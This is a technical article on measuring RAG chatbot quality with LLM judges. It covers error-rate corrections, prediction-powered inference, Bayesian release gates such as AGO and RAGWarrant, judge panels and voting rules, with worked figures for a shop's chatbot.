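u = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.40 (4 of 10) and a specificity of 0.978 (88 of 90). When it flags 6% of answers, the share that is actually ungrounded (u) is 10%, so a pass rate of 94% means that 90% of answers are grounded. When it flags 10%, u is about 21%, so a pass rate of 90% means that only about 79% are grounded. A 4-point fall in the pass rate therefore corresponds to a fall of nearly 11 points in the share of grounded answers.

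The sensitivity estimate is the weak point because the shop based it on only ten ungrounded answers. Catching 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 12% to 74% (95% interval). At those extremes, a 90% pass rate would mean that 22% or 89% of the answers are grounded, a range too wide to be useful. If the judge had caught 20 out of 50, the range for the grounded share would be 68% to 85%. But when one answer in ten is ungrounded, finding 50 of them means labelling about 500 answers. The shop can't save work by labelling only the answers the judge flags, because the ungrounded answers it misses are all among those it passes.

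The formula can also give impossible results. If the judge flagged only 1% of a new batch, u would be −3%, because false alarms alone should make it flag about 2%. A negative result usually means the sample is small or the error rates have changed.

Error rates do change between systems, but figures from *The RAT* show that one system's error rates can still work well for others. GPT-4o-mini judged whether three retrievers had found everything needed to answer questions from HotpotQA, where each question needs two Wikipedia passages. For the embedding-based retriever, it reported success 26% of the time when the true rate was 15%. Applying that retriever's error rates to the other two gives 23% for both, when the true rates were 21% and 22%.

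The same exercise fails for the answering models. The judge reported that 57% of Apertus's answers, 55% of Gemma's and 52% of Qwen's were correct. The true rates were all between 30% and 33%, with Qwen slightly ahead, so the judge overstated all three and ranked them wrongly. (One of the paper's tables gives 21% for all three, which fits neither its main results nor the judge's measured error rates.) Correcting Apertus's score with the judge's error rates on Apertus's answers gives 31%, but using its error rates on Qwen's answers gives 40%. The judge accepted 43% of Apertus's wrong answers and 32% of Qwen's. Some of those answers may have been right, because the true rates come from exact matching with a reference answer, which counts a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently.

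So the shop's 79% holds only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new version as on the old one. Such consistency is least likely if the developers tuned the new version to the judge.

### A few human labels and many judge scores

Another approach combines the two sources of labels directly. Saad-Falcon, Khattab and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, built an early RAG framework around it. A developer supplies passages from the system's own field, at least five example questions with answers, and about 150 or more answers labelled by people. The framework then works in three stages:

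1. A language model (FLAN-T5 XXL in the original work) writes questions and answers from the passages, including deliberately bad examples such as irrelevant passages and incorrect answers.
2. Those examples train the judges.
3. The judges grade a sample of each system's output, and a method called prediction-powered inference combines their verdicts with the human labels to produce an interval.

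In its simplest form, the method's estimate is

estimate = (average judge score on the unlabelled answers) + (average of human label − judge score on the labelled answers)

The second term measures how far the judge is off, on average, and moves the estimate by that amount. The squared standard error is

SE² = Var(judge score) / N + Var(human label − judge score) / n

where N is the number of unlabelled answers and n the number of labelled ones. Since judge scores are cheap, N can be very large and the first part nearly disappears. The second part shrinks only if the developer labels more answers or finds a judge that makes fewer mistakes.

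The method assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones. It doesn't assume that the judge is accurate, because a bad judge only makes the interval wider. Suppose the shop ignored the sampling condition and combined its old labels with the judge's verdicts on the new version. People had found 90% of the old answers grounded and the judge 94%, so the method would subtract 4 points from the new pass rate and give 86%, not 79%. The error-rate formula holds the judge's sensitivity and specificity constant, while this method holds the average gap between judge and people constant. If the new version is worse, the judge has more ungrounded answers to miss, and the gap grows. The shop therefore needs fresh labels from the new version.

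Even then, its judge adds almost no precision. Suppose people label 100 new answers, with the same results as before, and the judge grades 1,000 more. The human labels alone give a pass rate of 90%, plus or minus 5.9 points. Adding the judge's verdicts narrows the margin only to 5.7 points, because the judge is wrong on 8 answers in 100, hardly better than a judge that passed everything, which would be wrong on 10. A judge that was wrong on only 2 in 100 would reduce the margin to 3.3 points, which would take about 310 human labels without a judge.

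Saad-Falcon and colleagues originally reported that, across six tasks, the framework evaluated RAG systems accurately with a few hundred human labels, and that its judges still worked after the type of question or document changed. Those judges were small trained models from 2023. GPT-4o's performance varied widely across RAGBench's twelve kinds of document, which is a reason not to expect the same results elsewhere.

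More recent work has found smaller gains. *The RAT* combines human and judge labels in one Bayesian model, which treats each judge verdict as a noisy measurement of whether the answer is correct. Adding 5,000 answers labelled only by GPT-4o-mini to 200 labelled by humans narrowed the interval for the share of correct answers from 12.5 percentage points to 11.5. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, about 35 more human labels would have narrowed it as much.

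What people label matters as well as how many answers they label. *The RAT* also measures how often an answering model behaves properly, which means answering correctly when the passages contain the answer and declining when they don't. For Qwen, a label for whether retrieval succeeded gave 66% of the information about proper behaviour that full labelling would give, while a label for whether the answer was correct gave 29%. The retrieval label is usually enough to tell whether the model behaved properly, because when the right passages are missing, any answer is a failure and declining is a success. A shop that only wants to know how many customers got a correct answer should label the answers instead.

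### A release gate with four outcomes

Zeloni and colleagues designed AGO, the quality gate that consultants use with clients, to turn an estimate and its interval into a decision. It begins with checks that need no judge, such as whether the answer relies on the required version of a document or contains personal data. The judge then scores context relevance, groundedness and answer relevance. If the judge returns something unusable, like a score of 7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gate sends the case to a person and records an error rather than a zero, which would look like the score for a terrible answer.

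Each test case then gets one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | When a case gets it | Effect on the whole version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promote | It passes every check that counts | The version goes ahead only if every case has this outcome |
| Manual review | It fails a check that isn't critical | A person decides |
| Block | It fails a critical check, such as one for leaked personal data | One such case blocks the version |
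| Not evaluable | No check produced a result | A person decides, unless every case is like this, in which case the whole version is not evaluable |

The last outcome is the unusual one. Under AGO, missing evidence can delay a release but can never count in its favour.

The gate also estimates a pass rate for each category of question. It starts from a uniform prior, which has the same effect as having already seen one pass and one failure, and then adds the results. If k of n cases pass, the estimate is

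mean = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

With a uniform prior, 17 passes in 20 give a posterior mean pass rate of 18/22, or 0.82, with a 95% interval from about 0.64 to 0.95. For 170 passes in 200, the mean is 0.85 and the interval runs from 0.79 to 0.89. Someone who reads only "85% passed" would miss this difference in uncertainty.

The gate calculates an overall rate by weighting each category by its share of the test set, unless the developer supplies other weights. Suppose the shop tests 20 questions about returns, of which 17 pass, and 20 about opening hours, which all pass. The overall estimate is 0.89. If only a tenth of real questions are about returns, it should be 0.94. If most of the money the shop loses through mistakes is lost on returns, it might reasonably give returns more weight, which would bring the estimate below 0.89.

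Finally, the gate compares the new version (B) with the old one (A) by calculating

ρ = P(p_B < p_A − δ)

which is the probability, given the test results, that the new version's pass rate is worse by more than a margin δ, normally 3 points. By default, a ρ of 0.8 or more blocks the release and a ρ between 0.5 and 0.8 sends it to a person. A stricter profile starts the reviews at 0.4.

### Checking the judge before it can block anything

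Until a judge passes a test on the client's material, its scores can be used to refer cases to a person but not to block a release. Two people label and adjudicate the test cases. Zeloni and colleagues require at least 30 cases for a rough check and 100 for a serious one. The rarer label must make up at least 30% of the cases, and some cases should be borderline. To pass, the judge needs a good enough result at the lower end of its interval, not only on average.

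A hundred cases is still a modest number. If 30 of the answers are ungrounded and the judge catches 12, its sensitivity could be anywhere between 23% and 59%. The enriched mix is good for measuring error rates, but the developer can't reliably use the same set to estimate the chatbot's pass rate, because the set's share of bad answers is artificial.

Any change to the judge's model, rubric or threshold cancels the approval and requires a new test. Developers can't apply that rule to changes they don't know about, and Zeloni and colleagues note that providers alter hosted models without notice. Scale AI's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* reports that in the company's internal experiments, results on the same test varied by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. Rerunning a fixed set of labelled answers before each release would reveal such a shift, and the only expense would be the judge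 calls.

### How many bad releases the gate stops

Zeloni and colleagues tested the comparison between versions in a simulation, with 1,000 repetitions for each condition. The old version passed 80–90% of cases, depending on the category, and the new version's pass rate was 5 points lower, the same, or 5 points higher. They compared the stricter profile with a simple rule that releases the new version unless its observed pass rate is more than 3 points below the old one's.

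| New version | Test cases | Simple rule releases | AGO releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points worse | 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% |
| 5 points worse | 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Unchanged | 20 | 59.7% | 51.4% |
| Unchanged | 200 | 82.1% | 76.2% |
| 5 points better | 20 | 76.7% | 71.5% |
| 5 points better | 200 | 99.8% | 99.4% |

Across all sample sizes, AGO released 22–35% of the worsened versions, while the simple rule released 29–42%. But AGO also held back more versions that hadn't changed (24% versus 18% with 200 cases).

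The improvement comes from the stricter threshold. With the default threshold, the gate released 30–44% of worsened versions, which is no better than the simple rule. A simple rule with a smaller tolerance might therefore do as well as the stricter profile, but the simulation didn't include one.

The simulation is hard to apply to a real release for two reasons. It covers only the statistical comparison, but the full gate also sends a version to a person if any case fails. A version with the simulated pass rates would pass all 20 cases only about 5% of the time, so people would decide nearly every release. The simulation also treats every pass or fail as correct. The shop's judge shrinks real differences to 0.38 of their size, so a chatbot that was 5 points worse would look less than 2 points worse, which is within the 3-point margin, however many test cases were run.

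### Who has to prove what

AGO's comparison releases a new version unless there is enough evidence that it is worse. Krueger, Krause and Pocquette (2026), in *RAGWarrant*, put the burden of proof on the new version. Their open-source tool promotes a change only if

lower bound of (new quality − old quality) ≥ −δ

and the change also clearly reduces cost or delay. The developer has to fix δ, the acceptable loss of quality, before seeing the final results. Security failures or missing records rule a change out however much money it saves. If the interval crosses the limit, the outcome is "inconclusive", and the old version stays.

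On 249 HotpotQA questions, one setup made about two fewer retrieval calls per question, but its quality score fell by 0.041. The project's margin for an acceptable drop was often 0.01, and the tool rejected the setup. If only retrieval calls had been measured, the change would have looked like a success. On 571 CRAG questions, a setup that saved 1.8 calls lost only 0.005 in quality and stayed within its margin.

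The tool also recorded results that later tests did not confirm. One cheaper setup did well on 12 generated answers, but the saving did not recur in three repeats or with two other answering models. A rule for predicting risky changes passed all its validation tests but then let quality drop in three of four new samples. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their quality scores come from automatic measures with no human check, and that they haven't measured how often the tool refuses a change that would have been fine.

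The stricter burden of proof can hold back many versions that are no worse. By a rough calculation, applying it to AGO's simulation with 200 cases per version, a 95% interval and a 3-point margin would release fewer than 1% of the worsened versions but only about 14% of the unchanged ones. The right rule depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do. If a wrong answer about refunds is a nuisance, AGO's approach wastes less time. If the chatbot gives medical advice, delaying an unchanged version for more testing does much less harm than releasing a worse one. Asking both versions the same questions and comparing the results pair by pair would make either rule more precise, and Zeloni and colleagues plan a version of their method that does this.

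### Several judges instead of one

A panel of judges looks like an easy way to reduce errors, and it is when the judges make different mistakes. If k judges are equally good and their errors have a correlation of r, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7. At 0.94, the lowest correlation that Yang and colleagues found between repeated votes by the same Qwen3 judge, five votes are worth 1.05. Yang and colleagues therefore want reports on judges to include an estimate of how far errors overlap. They make a related point about panels in which judges debate. A debate can change many verdicts, but unless the developer logs malformed replies and the default verdicts that replaced them, nobody can tell whether the arguments made the difference.

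Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This should help when some judges are near-copies of one model. But two excellent judges also agree, because both are usually right. Only human labels can distinguish shared accuracy from shared error.

*Who Judges the Judge?*, from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, uses human labels to choose a panel of judges for each answer. For each of ten judges, the researchers trained a small model to predict from features of the text, such as its length and topic, whether that judge's score would be close to a person's. For a new answer, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by that reliability. Here is how well each method's groundedness scores for RAG answers matched people's scores.

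| Method | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- |
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge (GPT-OSS 120B) | 0.63 |
| All ten, with fixed weights learned from human labels | 0.65 |
| Panel chosen for each answer | 0.68 |

A plain average of the judges' scores did worse than the best judge alone, so adding weak judges to a good one can make the result worse. Most of the gain over the plain average came from learning fixed weights, and choosing a new panel each time added another 0.03. *Who Judges the Judge?* reports only partial success on kinds of text the system hadn't trained on. A team without a large set of labels would probably do better with one good judge.

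The predicted reliabilities may be more useful than the panel. They were lower for answers the panel got wrong, so a developer could send answers with low predicted reliability to a person. The panel did worst on long answers, which people more often rate as partly grounded.

Panels also need a voting rule, and the right one depends on which kind of error the judges tend to make. Two projects in education chose opposite rules. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the monitoring of MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools that millions of teachers use. Only 0.6% of the judges' flags pointed to a real problem, so analysts spent nearly all their time on false alarms. The team began flagging an answer only if it failed every one of several repeated runs, softened the rubrics and chose a suitable model for each check. Precision rose to 49%, and confirmed false alarms fell by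 99%.

The 14 models tested in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, had the reverse problem. When checking feedback, they accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid. Majority voting cut the worst error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, because most of the judges missed the same invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least 4 of the 14 objected cut it to 2.8%. A statistical correction for each judge's bias cut it to 1.2% and needed only five sets of data with human labels, according to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*.

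The minority rule would have given MagicSchool even more false alarms, and unanimity would have made AICET's judges accept almost everything. The shop's judge is too lenient, as AICET's were. Unanimity could also miss answers that are only slightly wrong, because they are much more likely to get at least one pass. MagicSchool's figures don't rule this out. All 21 of its checks caught every case in a set of egregious failures, but Russell's team made that set artificially.

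### Advice from Google and others

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on advice that Google published in October 2026 on auditing judges. Google advises developers to grade the same output several times and treat large differences between the grades as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous. It also advises them to compare the judge with human experts, using statistics that correct for chance agreement. Finally, it recommends using a separate judge for each criterion and having at least two different models grade the same output.

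The advice on chance correction has strong support. Norman and colleagues found that switching from exact agreement to kappa lowered the scores of all 21 judges they tested, by 33 to 41 points on general chat data. The advice on repeated grading is sound but limited, because consistent scores don't show that a rubric is clear.

Google also suggests that comparing two models can reveal a decline in grading quality without immediate human review. In Lagonsin's account, the signal to watch is agreement between the models. A sudden disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but continued agreement is much weaker evidence that grading quality hasn't declined, as the comparison of GPT-4o with Llama on TREC citations showed.

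Recent work on rule-following supports using a separate judge for each criterion. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave judges one rule at a time and then the same rule inside a longer list. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as a violation of a rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but not when given the full set. When verdicts were inconsistent, the judges were nearly always more lenient with the longer list, and the inconsistency grew with the length of the list for every model tested.

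A shop that adds ten rules to its judge's prompt may therefore see its pass rate rise even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Liao and colleagues' result doesn't prove that the stricter verdict is right, and they tested rules for chatbot behaviour, not groundedness. Asking the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but clearer rules did. Separate calls avoid the problem but multiply the cost, so they are most useful for the few rules that can stop a release. The shop could check the rule on sale items in its own call and check tone and clarity together in another.
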